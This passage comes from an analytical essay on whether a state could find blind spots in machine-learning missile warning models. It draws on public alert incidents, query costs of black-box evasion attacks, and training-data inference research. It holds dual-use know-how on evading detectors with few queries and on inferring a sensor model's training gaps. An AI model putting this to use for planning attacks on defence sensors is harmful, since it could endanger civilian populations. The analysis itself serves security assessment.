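Public alerts look more promising to an adversary because they often include a place and a time. On 13 April 2023, the Japanese government announced at 7:26 a.m. that North Korea had launched a ballistic missile. It then told the people of Hokkaido to take shelter, warning that the missile would probably fall nearby at around 8 a.m., and withdrew the warning at 8:16, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Issues and Corrects North Korea Missile Evacuation Alert*. More than five million people live on the island, according to Reuters' *Japan stands by cancelled missile alert sent to millions of residents* (2023).

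The government disclosed more in defending the alert than in issuing it. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary, said that the missile had vanished from Japanese radar immediately after detection, and that later analysis had ruled out an impact on Japanese territory. The Jerusalem Post also quotes him as saying that the government issued the warning anyway to put people's safety first. JURIST's *Japan warns southern residents to take cover* (2024) says that his successor, Yoshimasa Hayashi, reported another disappearance from radar in May 2024, after the government had warned residents of southern Japan to take cover.

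Matsuno's televised statement that a radar had lost the missile left it unclear whether the radar had a blind spot, because a radar working correctly can also lose a missile that drops below the horizon or breaks up. North Korea presumably tracked its own missile, so it could tell better than anyone else which had happened. But Matsuno didn't say which radar had lost the missile or whether another sensor was still tracking it. The alert mainly reflected the government's policy of warning on weak evidence, since it would rather frighten five million people than fail to warn of one impact. An adversary can therefore learn little from such alerts about how strong the sensor data was.

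Ukraine is the most recent case, and a rare one in which an attacker launches missiles often enough to compare many reactions. In the past, American officials have passed launch warnings to Kyiv, which used them to sound alarms and prepare its air defences. On 13 October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had received no early warning of five ballistic missiles that hit the capital. *Ukraine had no intelligence from partners about missiles headed to Kyiv* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, also quotes a senior Ukrainian official who had heard the lapse described as a "failure", apparently caused by something like the weather.

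Other explanations followed within days. Ukrainian officials told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, that the United States seemed to have stopped sharing some intelligence. Donald Trump had already denied this, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied it again in Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Katola (2026), in *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, reported on 19 October that Rubio had pointed to a software problem in Ukraine's own warning system. Hours earlier, Zelenskyy had said the alerts were back. On 20 October Murdoch (2026), in *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, reported Zelenskyy saying again that the United States had restored them.

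Suppose a Russian analyst had noticed that the sirens in Kyiv were late. The analyst could not have concluded from this that a satellite had missed the plume, because clouds over the launch site, a software fault in Ukraine or a political decision in Washington would have caused the same delay. Zelenskyy's statements would have confirmed that the warnings had stopped, but American and Ukrainian officials disagreed in public about why, and none of them clearly blamed the sensors.

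### The balloons and the radar filter

American commanders came closest to publicly describing a real blind spot on February 6, 2023, two days after a fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, admitted to reporters that NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons, and called this failure a "domain awareness gap" (transcript in Andrew Erickson's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing on the High-Altitude Surveillance Balloon Recovery Efforts*, 2023). Intelligence agencies had found those flights afterwards by other means.

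On 12 February he explained part of the problem in a briefing transcribed in Andrew Erickson's *Off-Camera, On-The-Record Briefing* (2023). Air defence radars have "velocity gates", filters that discard echoes from slow objects. Without them, birds, cars and weather would fill the screens. A balloon drifts with the wind, so it can be slow enough for the filter to discard. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, said in PBS News' *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that such filters remove whatever doesn't match the threats operators expect. People had set this filter by hand, but it left a gap like one in a model's training data, because nobody had been looking for balloons.

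NORAD then adjusted its filters. Fighters shot down three more objects in three days, over Alaska on 10 February, the Yukon on the 11th and Lake Huron on the 12th (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). NORAD's Lieutenant General Pelletier later told Canadian members of parliament that the change let radars pick up slower objects with weaker echoes, but risked more false contacts from birds or dust (openparliament.ca). Lowering a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off.

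An outsider couldn't tell how much of the sudden run of detections came from the loosened filters, because NORAD had also told people to look harder at about the same time. Pelletier thought the filter change probably explained the detections. Melissa Dalton, a Pentagon official who briefed alongside VanHerck, said only that it "partly" did, and the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) used the same wording. VanHerck noted that operators were also on heightened alert.

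A single reaction can be confusing to watch. An observer who saw only the first evening of the response to the Lake Huron object would have recorded a false alarm. That evening, 11 February, radar operators picked up a contact heading for Montana and VanHerck sent fighters. The pilots found nothing in the fading light, the operators lost the track, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later a contact appeared further east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object.

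The lack of a reaction was just as misleading. In late January, NORAD knew about the big Chinese balloon before it reached Alaska. Other American agencies had warned NORAD a day before its ground radars could see it, according to the Heritage Foundation (2024). VanHerck tracked the balloon but didn't attack because it showed no hostile intent, and he later said that letting it fly on gave the Americans a chance to study it. To Beijing, its unchallenged passage over the Aleutians might have looked much like the earlier flights that NORAD had actually missed.

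The filter setting VanHerck disclosed was already out of date when he gave his briefing. The Heritage Foundation notes that operators can change velocity gates from their consoles, so knowing an old setting is of limited use. Adversaries could learn more about the new setting from later announcements. On 25 March 2023 NORAD (2023) announced that it had sent aircraft to investigate a radar track over Texas and found what was probably a hobbyist's balloon. Any reader could infer that an object as small as a hobby balloon could now set off a response, at least in that place and on that day.

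One government has said openly that it used an opponent's public statements in this way. In January 2024 South Korea's military reported that North Korea had fired more than 60 artillery rounds near the disputed sea border on a Saturday, after about 200 the day before. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, replied that the North had only set off explosive powder that Saturday, to test South Korean detection. The Independent quotes her as saying that the South had "misjudged the blasting sound as the sound of gunfire". Seoul called this crude psychological warfare. If her account is true, Seoul's announcement gave Pyongyang a count of shells that were never fired. If it is false, the announcement was accurate and Kim was trying to discredit a working sensor. Public evidence can't settle which account is true, since both governments had reasons to mislead.

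### How much can ten tests teach?

Information theory gives a way to put a number on an unreliable reaction. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the observer reads the answer correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are equally common in both directions, each answer is worth at most

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

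Suppose an adversary wants to know whether a model detected its missile, and reads the defender's reaction correctly 80 percent of the time. That figure is invented, and looks high given the cases above. Adding the two logarithmic terms, −0.258 and −0.464, to 1 gives at most 0.278 bits per test. Ten tests yield at most 2.78 bits, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely possibilities, since 2 to the power of 2.78 is 6.9.

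| Reaction read correctly | Most bits per test | Possibilities that ten tests can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |
| 95% | 0.71 | about 140 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 7 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

An adversary with a list of 1,024 equally plausible blind spots could find the right one in ten launches if it chose its tests well and got perfect feedback. If the feedback were correct only 80 percent of the time, the same ten launches would leave the adversary about as uncertain as if it had 150 equally plausible candidates left.

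Some channels could reveal more than a yes or a no. A public alert with a predicted place and time might carry several bits if it came straight from the sensor data. Timing could also matter, because if a satellite's model missed a missile that radar caught minutes later, the final reaction might look the same but arrive late.

Other features of a real warning system lower the figure. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so repeating a test helps average them out. If a defender never reacts in public, an adversary would learn no more from a thousand launches than from one. Lying every time would protect the defender less well, because an adversary who discovered the pattern could reverse each answer. A defender that wants to reveal nothing should make its visible reactions independent of what its sensors detect.

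The 80 percent also has to describe the model itself, which is harder for an adversary to observe than the system around it. If a filter like the Space Force's wrongly marked down a real missile and an operator overruled it, the system would outwardly react just as it would have if the model had been correct.

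## How many tests would it take to find a blind spot?

An adversary would learn very little from ten test launches with unreliable feedback, but computer scientists now routinely fool image classifiers with fewer than a hundred queries. Whether a state could fool a warning model with similarly few tests depends on what it wants to find out, how many detections it can tolerate and how much it knows at the start. Nobody has published a query count for a missile warning model, so the evidence comes from mathematics and laboratory work on images.

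### Evading a detector without mapping it

An attacker doesn't need to understand a whole detector to get past it. In 2005 the computer scientists Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek turned this into a precise problem. The attacker starts with the input it would most like to get through, such as a spam email that a filter blocks, and looks for the cheapest change that gets it past. If *a* is the preferred input and *x* is an altered version, the cost of the change is

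cost(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the features and *c*ᵢ is the price of altering feature *i* by one unit. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries it takes to find an undetected version whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible. They solved the problem for linear detectors, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, by working out the whole boundary first.

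Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that an attacker can skip that step and search directly for a small change that evades detection. Their method works on any detector for which either the detected or the undetected inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside it. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, *D*. Reconstructing the boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many, according to a longer version of the paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010).

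The method is simplest when the detected inputs form the convex set. The attacker picks a cost *C* and spends all of it on one feature at a time, up and then down, which takes 2*D* queries. If the detector catches every one, convexity guarantees that it would also catch any other change costing *C* or less, so the attacker has to raise *C*. If the detector misses one, the attacker can lower *C*. The number of rounds is

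*L* = ⌈log₂ (log₂(*C*high / *C*low) / log₂(1 + ε))⌉,

where *C*low and *C*high are the bounds the attacker starts with and the brackets mean rounding up.

Rule B, the invented detector that reports a missile when brightness and burn time are both at least 5, has a convex detected region. Suppose an attacker wants a missile with brightness 6 and burn time 6 to escape detection with the smallest total change to those two features. If the attacker knows only that this smallest change is between 0.25 and 4, getting within 10 percent of it takes five rounds of at most four queries each, or at most 20 queries. With 40 features instead of two, the same precision could take 400 queries.

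Nelson and colleagues found a version that needs fewer queries when a search has many rounds, but they also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features if the detected region is convex. The Space Force's track filter uses dozens of features, so such a guarantee would take dozens of tests even if the attacker could set each feature separately and read every answer perfectly. An attacker might get lucky and need fewer.

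Convexity also rules out the case that matters most here. A convex set has no holes, but a gap in the training data could leave a pocket of missed inputs surrounded by detected ones, and the search could skip over it. Another weakness, according to the longer paper, is that a search starting from the attack the adversary wants to make tends to reveal the adversary's intentions. Nelson and colleagues could ignore this because they were studying the worst case for the defender, but a state that tests missiles in public would have to take it into account.

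### How decision-based attacks search

Neural networks that classify images have much more complicated boundaries, so attackers use methods without such guarantees. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's final label. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes a pattern that most of these attacks share.

The attack begins with a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the pixels, and a photo that the model labels correctly. It finds how far the photo must move in that direction before the label changes. It usually does this by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a distance that is too short and one that is long enough, and keeping the half where the label changes. Then it adjusts the direction slightly and checks whether the label changes at a shorter distance. It repeats both steps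 until the change to the photo is small enough for the attacker's purpose.

The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. The Boundary Attack of 2018 takes small random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the original photo. HopSkipJump tests many random points around its current position and uses the results to estimate how the boundary slopes. RayS searches only directions in which every pixel goes up or down by the same amount. It reverses the sign for one block of pixels, uses one query to check whether the boundary is now closer, and does a full binary search only if it is.

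Researchers measure the size of a change in two main ways. One is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other, called the ℓ₂ distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### From 100,000 queries to fewer than 100

The original Boundary Attack took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the same figure for large datasets such as ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. That figure applies to a search for the smallest possible change, with no fixed limit or success rate, so comparing it directly with later figures exaggerates the progress. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran the attack on ImageNet and stopped at an ℓ₂ distance of 10, it took a median of 4,555 queries.

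Attacks have still improved a lot. On the same model, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 8/255, HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries to succeed on about half of the photos, and RayS took 328.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, focused on attacks that use far fewer tests. They attacked 200 ImageNet photos classified by a standard network, ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 0.05. Their method, DPAttack, builds on RayS and ADBA, a more recent attack of the same type.

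| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 15% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55% | 66% | 97.5% |

A second version of DPAttack fooled the model on 20.5 percent of photos within five queries. The researchers picked that version's setting after seeing which gave the best average results, which an attacker with one target can't do. The version in the table chooses the setting automatically, which takes about 15 queries per photo. Under the same limit of 0.05, it had a success rate of 50 percent within 100 queries on ObjectNet, a different photo collection, and of 75 to 100 percent on four commercial image-labelling services, typically after about 20 queries.

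Much of the reduction in queries comes from a better first guess. DPAttack builds its starting direction from the photo's own statistics before sending any queries, because image models tend to be sensitive to the kinds of pattern that are strong in ordinary photos. On average, the boundary was only 0.078 away in that direction, compared with 0.518 in the starting direction of RayS. An attacker can also get directions from a surrogate model, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. The low query counts therefore reflect years of public research on image models, and someone attacking a secret warning model would have much less research to draw on.

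These attacks also had an easy goal, since any wrong label counted, even mistaking one of ImageNet's many dog breeds for another. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to force one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, with a looser limit of 0.2 per pixel, they succeeded on 17.1 percent of photos within 500 queries and 40.2 percent within 5,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they attacked a model hardened by training on adversarial examples. With a limit of 0.03, they succeeded on only 5.7 percent within 5,000 queries. A state that wanted its missile mistaken for a space launch would face this harder problem.

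A filter that only separates real tracks from false ones has a single wrong answer for each input. The nearest published comparison is *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026), which tested the ADBA attack on eight models that decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper is blank or filled. With 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 16/255, seven of the eight models still read about half of the images correctly. Half of the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so the attack may have worked in only one direction. If warning models are lopsided in the same way, an adversary might easily make clutter look like a missile but be unable to hide a real one.

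### When getting caught is the main cost

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for security systems, because an attacker pays more for a flagged query, one that the detector recognises as bad. Someone who uploads a thousand harmless pictures to a social network attracts little attention, but may lose the account after several forbidden ones. They therefore write the attacker's cost as

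cost = *Q*total × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged,

where *Q*total is the number of all queries, *Q*flagged is the number of flagged ones, *c*₀ is the basic price of any query and *c*flagged is the extra price of being flagged.

They counted both kinds of query for existing attacks on ImageNet. A query counted as flagged if the model still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. As before, the counts are medians at the point where about half the photos met the limit.

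| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ₂ distance 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ distance 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ distance 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ distance 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. This is hard to avoid when an attack works close to the boundary, because a random step from there is about equally likely to land on either side.

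The researchers then redesigned the attacks to approach the boundary from the undetected side, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Across three image tasks, with a limit of 8/255 and success on about half of the images, the redesigned RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. The tradeoff was worse for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet at an ℓ₂ distance of 10, the redesigned version made about a third fewer flagged queries but about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, or more than a million per photo.

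Salmani and colleagues object that a million undetected queries can be a greater burden on an attacker than the detected ones they replace. At the social network X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, a million queries would use up about 400 accounts. Their own search gives the two kinds of query different weights. If a detected query counts as much as three undetected ones, the search tests a quarter of the way along the remaining range instead of halfway. They report weighted query totals up to 40 percent lower than those of earlier attacks.

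For missile tests, the basic price *c*₀ is the price of a missile. The redesigned HopSkipJump is probably worth using only when a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one, and the ratio for missile tests is far lower. The redesigned RayS is worth using at a much lower ratio, but it still avoids detections by making more queries, each of which would require another missile. States also expect others to detect their test launches, and detection doesn't prevent further tests the way closing an account prevents further queries. A detected test mainly hurts the state by letting the defender record the missile's signature.

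### One threshold among 64 settings

A small example shows how many more tests an adversary needs if it is cautious. Suppose the adversary can make a test object more or less conspicuous, on an invented scale from 1 to 64. The detector catches every object at or above an unknown threshold. The adversary already knows that the detector catches objects set to 64, so the threshold could be any of the 64 settings.

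If every test gives a correct answer and the adversary isn't worried about detection, it tests setting 32 first. If the detector catches the object, the threshold is 32 or lower. Otherwise it is 33 or higher. Each test halves the possibilities, so six tests are enough. On average three of them end in detection, and in the worst case all six do.

An adversary that can tolerate only one detection has to start at setting 1 and go up one step at a time. This can take 63 tests, or 64 if the adversary doesn't assume that the detector catches the top setting. Mathematicians call this the egg-dropping problem, in which someone with a limited supply of eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

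A second permitted detection greatly reduces the number of tests needed, to at most 11. The adversary can test settings 11, 21, 30, 38 and so on, with each jump one shorter than the last. After the first detection, it returns to the last safe setting and moves up one setting at a time. If the detector catches setting 11, for example, there are ten lower settings to try, which makes 11 tests in total. The jumps get shorter to make up for the tests already used. Debenedetti and colleagues use a simpler version with equal jumps, which needs up to 16 tests. With three permitted detections, the adversary needs at most seven tests, only one more than with no limit.

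Unreliable feedback quickly raises the number of tests needed. If the adversary reads the reaction correctly 80 percent of the time, each test yields at most 0.278 bits of information, so a dependable answer takes at least around 20 tests with any method. The obvious method, repeating each of the six tests 13 times and taking the majority result, requires 78 launches and gives about a 96 percent chance of finding the right threshold.

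Misreadings are an even bigger problem for the cautious search, because a single one can end it. If the adversary mistakes an undetected test for a detected one 20 percent of the time, it has only an 11 percent chance of getting through ten undetected tests without making that mistake.

### When the blind spot is a pocket

The halving method works only because the settings are ordered by how conspicuous they are, so one detection rules out every more conspicuous setting. If several features each have their own threshold, the number of clean tests rises gradually, to 12 for two thresholds and 18 for three.

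A pocket that depends on a combination of features can take far more tests to find. Two features with 64 settings each give 4,096 combinations, and three give 262,144. A detection at one combination is little evidence of detection at the others, so in the worst case the adversary has to try them one by one.

The size of the pocket then matters more than the search method. If it covers 10 percent of the combinations, 29 random tests give a 95 percent chance of hitting it. If it covers 1 percent, the adversary needs 299 tests for the same chance. The model detects every test before the first success, so nobody could carry out this search secretly. An adversary with a good theory about what the training data lacked could need far fewer tests than a random search, and that theory might save more launches than any improvement in the search method.

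### How many missiles do states test?

Sodders's figures imply about 65 real missile events a year from all countries combined. Any one country must account for fewer, and most of its launches have other purposes that limit how much they can be used to test another country's sensors. The table assumes that one state can devote ten launches a year to probing. That figure is invented and probably too high.

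| Aim | Tests | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold among 64, perfect feedback | 6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with at most two detections | 11 | 1.1 |
| The same, with feedback that is right 80% of the time and no limit on detections | 78 | 7.8 |
| A pocket covering 10% of combinations, perfect feedback, 95% chance | 29 | 2.9 |
| A pocket covering 1% of combinations, perfect feedback, 95% chance | 299 | 29.9 |
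| As many queries as RayS used per ImageNet photo, limit 8/255, about half fooled | 328 | 32.8 |

A state could therefore find a single threshold within about a year if it could see the model's outputs clearly, but the record of public reactions makes that doubtful. Anything closer to the laboratory attacks would take decades, and the defender will probably replace its satellites and software before then.

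The number of launches only approximates the number of queries. One flight could release several objects, and each would be a separate query to a radar, though not to a satellite that watches the plume. A country at war may also launch far more missiles, as Russia has against Ukraine, but it builds them to hit targets and has little reason to vary them one feature at a time.

### What doesn't carry over to missiles

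A digital attacker can submit the same file twice and get the same answer, and can change the file by tiny amounts. Many of these attacks locate the boundary between two answers to within a thousandth of the search range. Even an ordinary image file limits how small the changes can be. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, they could not change a pixel by less than 1/255. They found that detector much harder to evade than their laboratory models, and thought the coarser steps were the likely reason.

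Two launches of the same missile never look exactly alike, because the weather, the viewing angle and the engine's performance all vary. If this variation moved an object up or down by four settings on the 64-point scale, the adversary could not tell neighbouring thresholds apart. It might settle for knowing the threshold to within eight settings, which takes only three clear test results, and then stay well below it. But that would require a larger change to the missile, which may reduce its range or payload.

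The ballot experiment gives some idea of how badly physical variation can damage a finely tuned result. Acharya and colleagues ran the search on a computer, then printed and scanned the finished images. After that, ADBA's images fooled only two of the eight models, and the other six read every bubble correctly. An adversary that tested real missiles would get results that already included real-world effects, but the variation in every query would make its search slower and less certain.

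Many of the algorithms also rely on inputs that nobody could build. They often start from a picture that the model already puts in the wrong class and test blends of that picture and the original. An attacker can blend two photos but can't build an object halfway between a missile and a glint of sunlight. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an attacker has to find a real object that produces the features it wants, and that some combinations of features may not correspond to any.

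A successful search also reveals little beyond its own target. The query counts for images are the number of queries needed to fool the model on one photo, and the attacker has to start again for the next. By analogy, an adversary might learn from a series of tests that one missile on one trajectory escapes detection, but learn little about a different missile or a launch from another site.

The biggest difference is that the defender can also learn from the tests. Nelson and colleagues assumed a detector that does not change during the search, and left open whether their approach would work against one that adapts. Suppose the threshold in the 64-setting example is 41. The six tests would be at 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41, and the detector would catch those at 48, 44, 42 and 41. The defender would then have four recordings of unusually faint objects. If it adds them to the training data and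 the threshold drops to 35, a missile designed for setting 38 will no longer get through.

Tests that the model misses are safer for the adversary, but only if no other sensor records them. A radar might track a missile that the satellite's model missed, which would give the defender a labelled example of the blind spot. The defender could then retrain the model without visibly reacting, and the adversary would still believe the blind spot existed.

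## Can an adversary infer what the model was trained on?

A state that knew what the training data lacked could start its search near a likely blind spot and avoid many launches. Computer scientists have several ways to extract such information by querying a model. In distribution inference, also called property inference, the attacker estimates overall features of the training data, such as the share of examples with some property. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model's behaviour and can then study the copy at leisure. The published experiments use public data, such as census records and photographs, and none involves a missile warning model.

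### The mix of examples

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define distribution inference as a guessing game. A trainer picks one of two distributions at random, draws a training set from it and trains a model. The attacker knows both candidates and guesses which one the trainer used, so a random guess is right half the time.

One simple attack needs only the model's labels. The attacker submits examples from each candidate distribution and guesses that the model was trained on the one where it makes the fewest mistakes, because models tend to do best on the kind of data they learned from. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) gives the example of an insurer querying a hospital's sepsis prediction model. The insurer could use the gaps in accuracy between age and race groups to tell whether the hospital had trained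 the model mainly on intensive-care patients or on the younger, more varied patients of its emergency department.

In a second version, the attacker also trains 50 models on each candidate distribution to learn what accuracy to expect. Suri and Evans tried both versions on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attacker had to say whether 38 or 65 percent of the people in the training data were women. The first version did no better than a coin toss, and the second was right 62.7 percent of the time. When the attacker had to say whether 0 or 87 percent were white, the second version was right 92.4 percent of the time.

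Other researchers had reported 97 percent on the first task, using an attack with full access to the model's internals. Suri and Evans got the same result when they copied that set-up, in which the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's. When they removed the overlap and made the training sets equal in size, the same attack reached only 62 percent. It had apparently relied on other differences between the datasets.

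They also convert an attack's success into the number of examples that the attacker would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well. For an attack that guesses correctly a fraction ω of the time, the number is

*n* = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log *r*,

where *r* depends on the two proportions. For most of the attacks they tested, *n* was less than two.

A state looking for a blind spot would want to know whether the training data contained any examples of a certain kind. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) calls this a property existence attack. If such examples make up either none of the data or a fraction α of it, then *r* = 1 − α. An attack that reveals as much as seeing two examples would could be right at most 93 percent of the time when α is 50 percent, 72 percent when it is 10 percent, and 57 percent when it is 1 percent.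 These figures are rough because real attacks leak more in some cases than in others, but it is clearly much harder to infer whether the data included a rare type of missile than one that would make up half the data.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on the size of the accuracy gap. If a model were right on 90 percent of one kind of object and 85 percent of another, an attacker would need about 235 examples of each, or 470 queries, to have a 95 percent chance of correctly telling which kind the model was better at.

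Later attacks do better, especially if the model also reveals how confident it is. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared a model's confidence scores with those of models they had trained themselves. Averaged over a range of proportions, they detected the share of women in census data 82.5 percent of the time with scores and 77.3 percent with labels alone. A poor choice of architecture reduced accuracy more, from an average of 86.9 percent when the attacker's models had a similar capacity to learn as the target to 72.7 percent when they didn't.

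Researchers have since extended these attacks to language models, as *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) recounts. In one method from *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the attacker has the model write many samples and counts how many show the property. This wouldn't work on a warning model, which only classifies what its sensors pick up.

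### One example at a time

Membership inference works because a model often fits its training examples more closely than other examples, so a training example usually has to be changed more before the model changes its label. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, measured this using only the model's labels. They changed a photo towards a plain white image in equal steps and counted the steps until the label changed. Some photos are easy for any model to classify, so they repeated the measurement on 256 models of their own, none of them trained on that photo. If the photo kept its label for many more steps on the target model than on those models, it was probably in the target model's training set.

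The attack worked best with 30 to 50 queries per photo, after a one-time set of 20,000 queries to label the attackers' own data. Without those 20,000 queries, it was only slightly weaker. Earlier attacks often needed more than 1,000 queries per photo. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) needed one query per photo, because it did the searching on other models before querying the target.

On three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attack by Li and colleagues scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance. A score in that range means the attack would rank a training photo above an unseen one about three times in four. When set to mislabel only one unseen photo in 1,000 as a training photo, it found between 1.6 and 2.9 percent of the training photos. These networks had largely memorised their data. They classified nearly every training photo correctly but only 66 to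 76 percent of new ones. On traffic-sign models that had memorised much less, the score fell to about 0.57.

A warning model might memorise the few real launches in its training data, which would help an attacker infer that they were used. But the attacker also has to submit the exact example it wants to test, which here is the defender's own sensor recording. The state that launched the missile knows the flight in detail but doesn't have that recording, and a second launch would produce a different one.

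### The price of a copy

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) made the most exact label-only copies so far, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each active for some inputs and inactive for others. The model's decision boundary bends where a unit switches between the two. The researchers followed the boundary, collected thousands of these bends, grouped those from the same unit, and used them to calculate each unit's settings, one layer at a time.

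Researchers copied four small networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on between 98.5 and 100 percent of random inputs. Copying each network with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and copying each one with six took about 106 billion. The networks with four hidden layers have only about 13,500 adjustable numbers, so copying one took roughly 390,000 queries per number.

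The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, however unrealistic. Even then, the basic method can fail on deep networks. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo found that a single unit that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that catching such a unit as it switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They proposed recovering the unit's settings from the next layer instead, and the 2026 attack uses this technique.

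A rough copy takes far fewer queries. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) trained a copy on the target model's outputs, choosing queries where the copy was least certain. On a dataset with 30 classes, the copy agreed with the original on 47 percent of inputs after 1,000 queries, 77 percent after 10,000 and 91 percent after 100,000. They then ran membership inference on the copy, which required no further queries to the original. It was right 88 percent of the time on the best copy, almost the same as on the original. They had deliberately made the original memorise its training data, and they started with 150 examples of similar data.

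### What a foreign state has to work with

An adversary could pay these prices only in missile launches. The table uses the same invented budget as before, ten test launches a year.

| Aim | Queries | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test one example for membership (Li and colleagues, without the labelling queries) | 30 | 3 |
| Tell 90% accuracy on one kind of object from 85% on another | 470 | 47 |
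| Make a copy with 91% agreement (Oksuz and colleagues) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Make a nearly exact copy of a small network (Ito and colleagues) | 5.3 billion | 530 million |

Only the single-query membership attack fits comfortably within the budget, and it requires the recording the adversary lacks. The table also assumes perfect feedback, which a state wouldn't have.

Many of the attacks also depend on models that the attacker trains on similar data. When Li and colleagues trained these models on photos from a different source, the share of one network's training photos they identified fell from 1.56 to 0.86 percent. A state without the defender's sensor data would probably have to use data that differs even more. On this evidence, a state can't realistically identify a warning model's training data by querying it.

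### The adversary's own test record

A state has an advantage over a laboratory attacker because it launched many of the missiles in the training data. It knows when and where it launched each one and how long the engines burned. If it also knows roughly where the foreign warning satellites were, it can list every one of its flights that they could have recorded. A design that has never flown can't be among the real recordings. The state can make this list without querying the model or revealing anything to the defender.

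This argument doesn't seem to appear in any public source on warning models, so it is an inference from how developers obtain their data. Falcone and colleagues come closest. They expect a model trained on known missiles to have trouble with a new one, but they don't discuss what the new missile's owner could deduce from that.

The list also gives a rough idea of the relative frequency of each missile in the defender's data. If a state has flown an old missile 50 times, a newer one nine times and its latest once, it knows that the defender has at most one real recording of the latest. A typical laboratory attack would reveal far less. Laboratory methods also require the attacker to supply its own guesses about the data, as Suri and Evans note, and a test record is a good source of them.

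The list is only an upper limit on the real recordings of that state's missiles. A satellite may have missed a flight, or developers may have thrown out recordings from older sensors, so the data could have gaps that the adversary doesn't know about. Launches by other countries could also fill gaps that the adversary expects. For example, missiles in several countries descend from the Soviet Scud, so a design that is new to one state may resemble missiles already in the data.

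Simulated examples are a bigger problem for the adversary, because developers may base them on intelligence. If a spy has passed on the drawings of a secret missile, the model may have trained on thousands of simulated launches of it before the first real one. Foreign spies will try hardest to find the designs the adversary most wants to hide, and the adversary can't count on knowing what they have stolen. Even without intelligence, engineers might have simulated a similar missile by varying the ones they knew.

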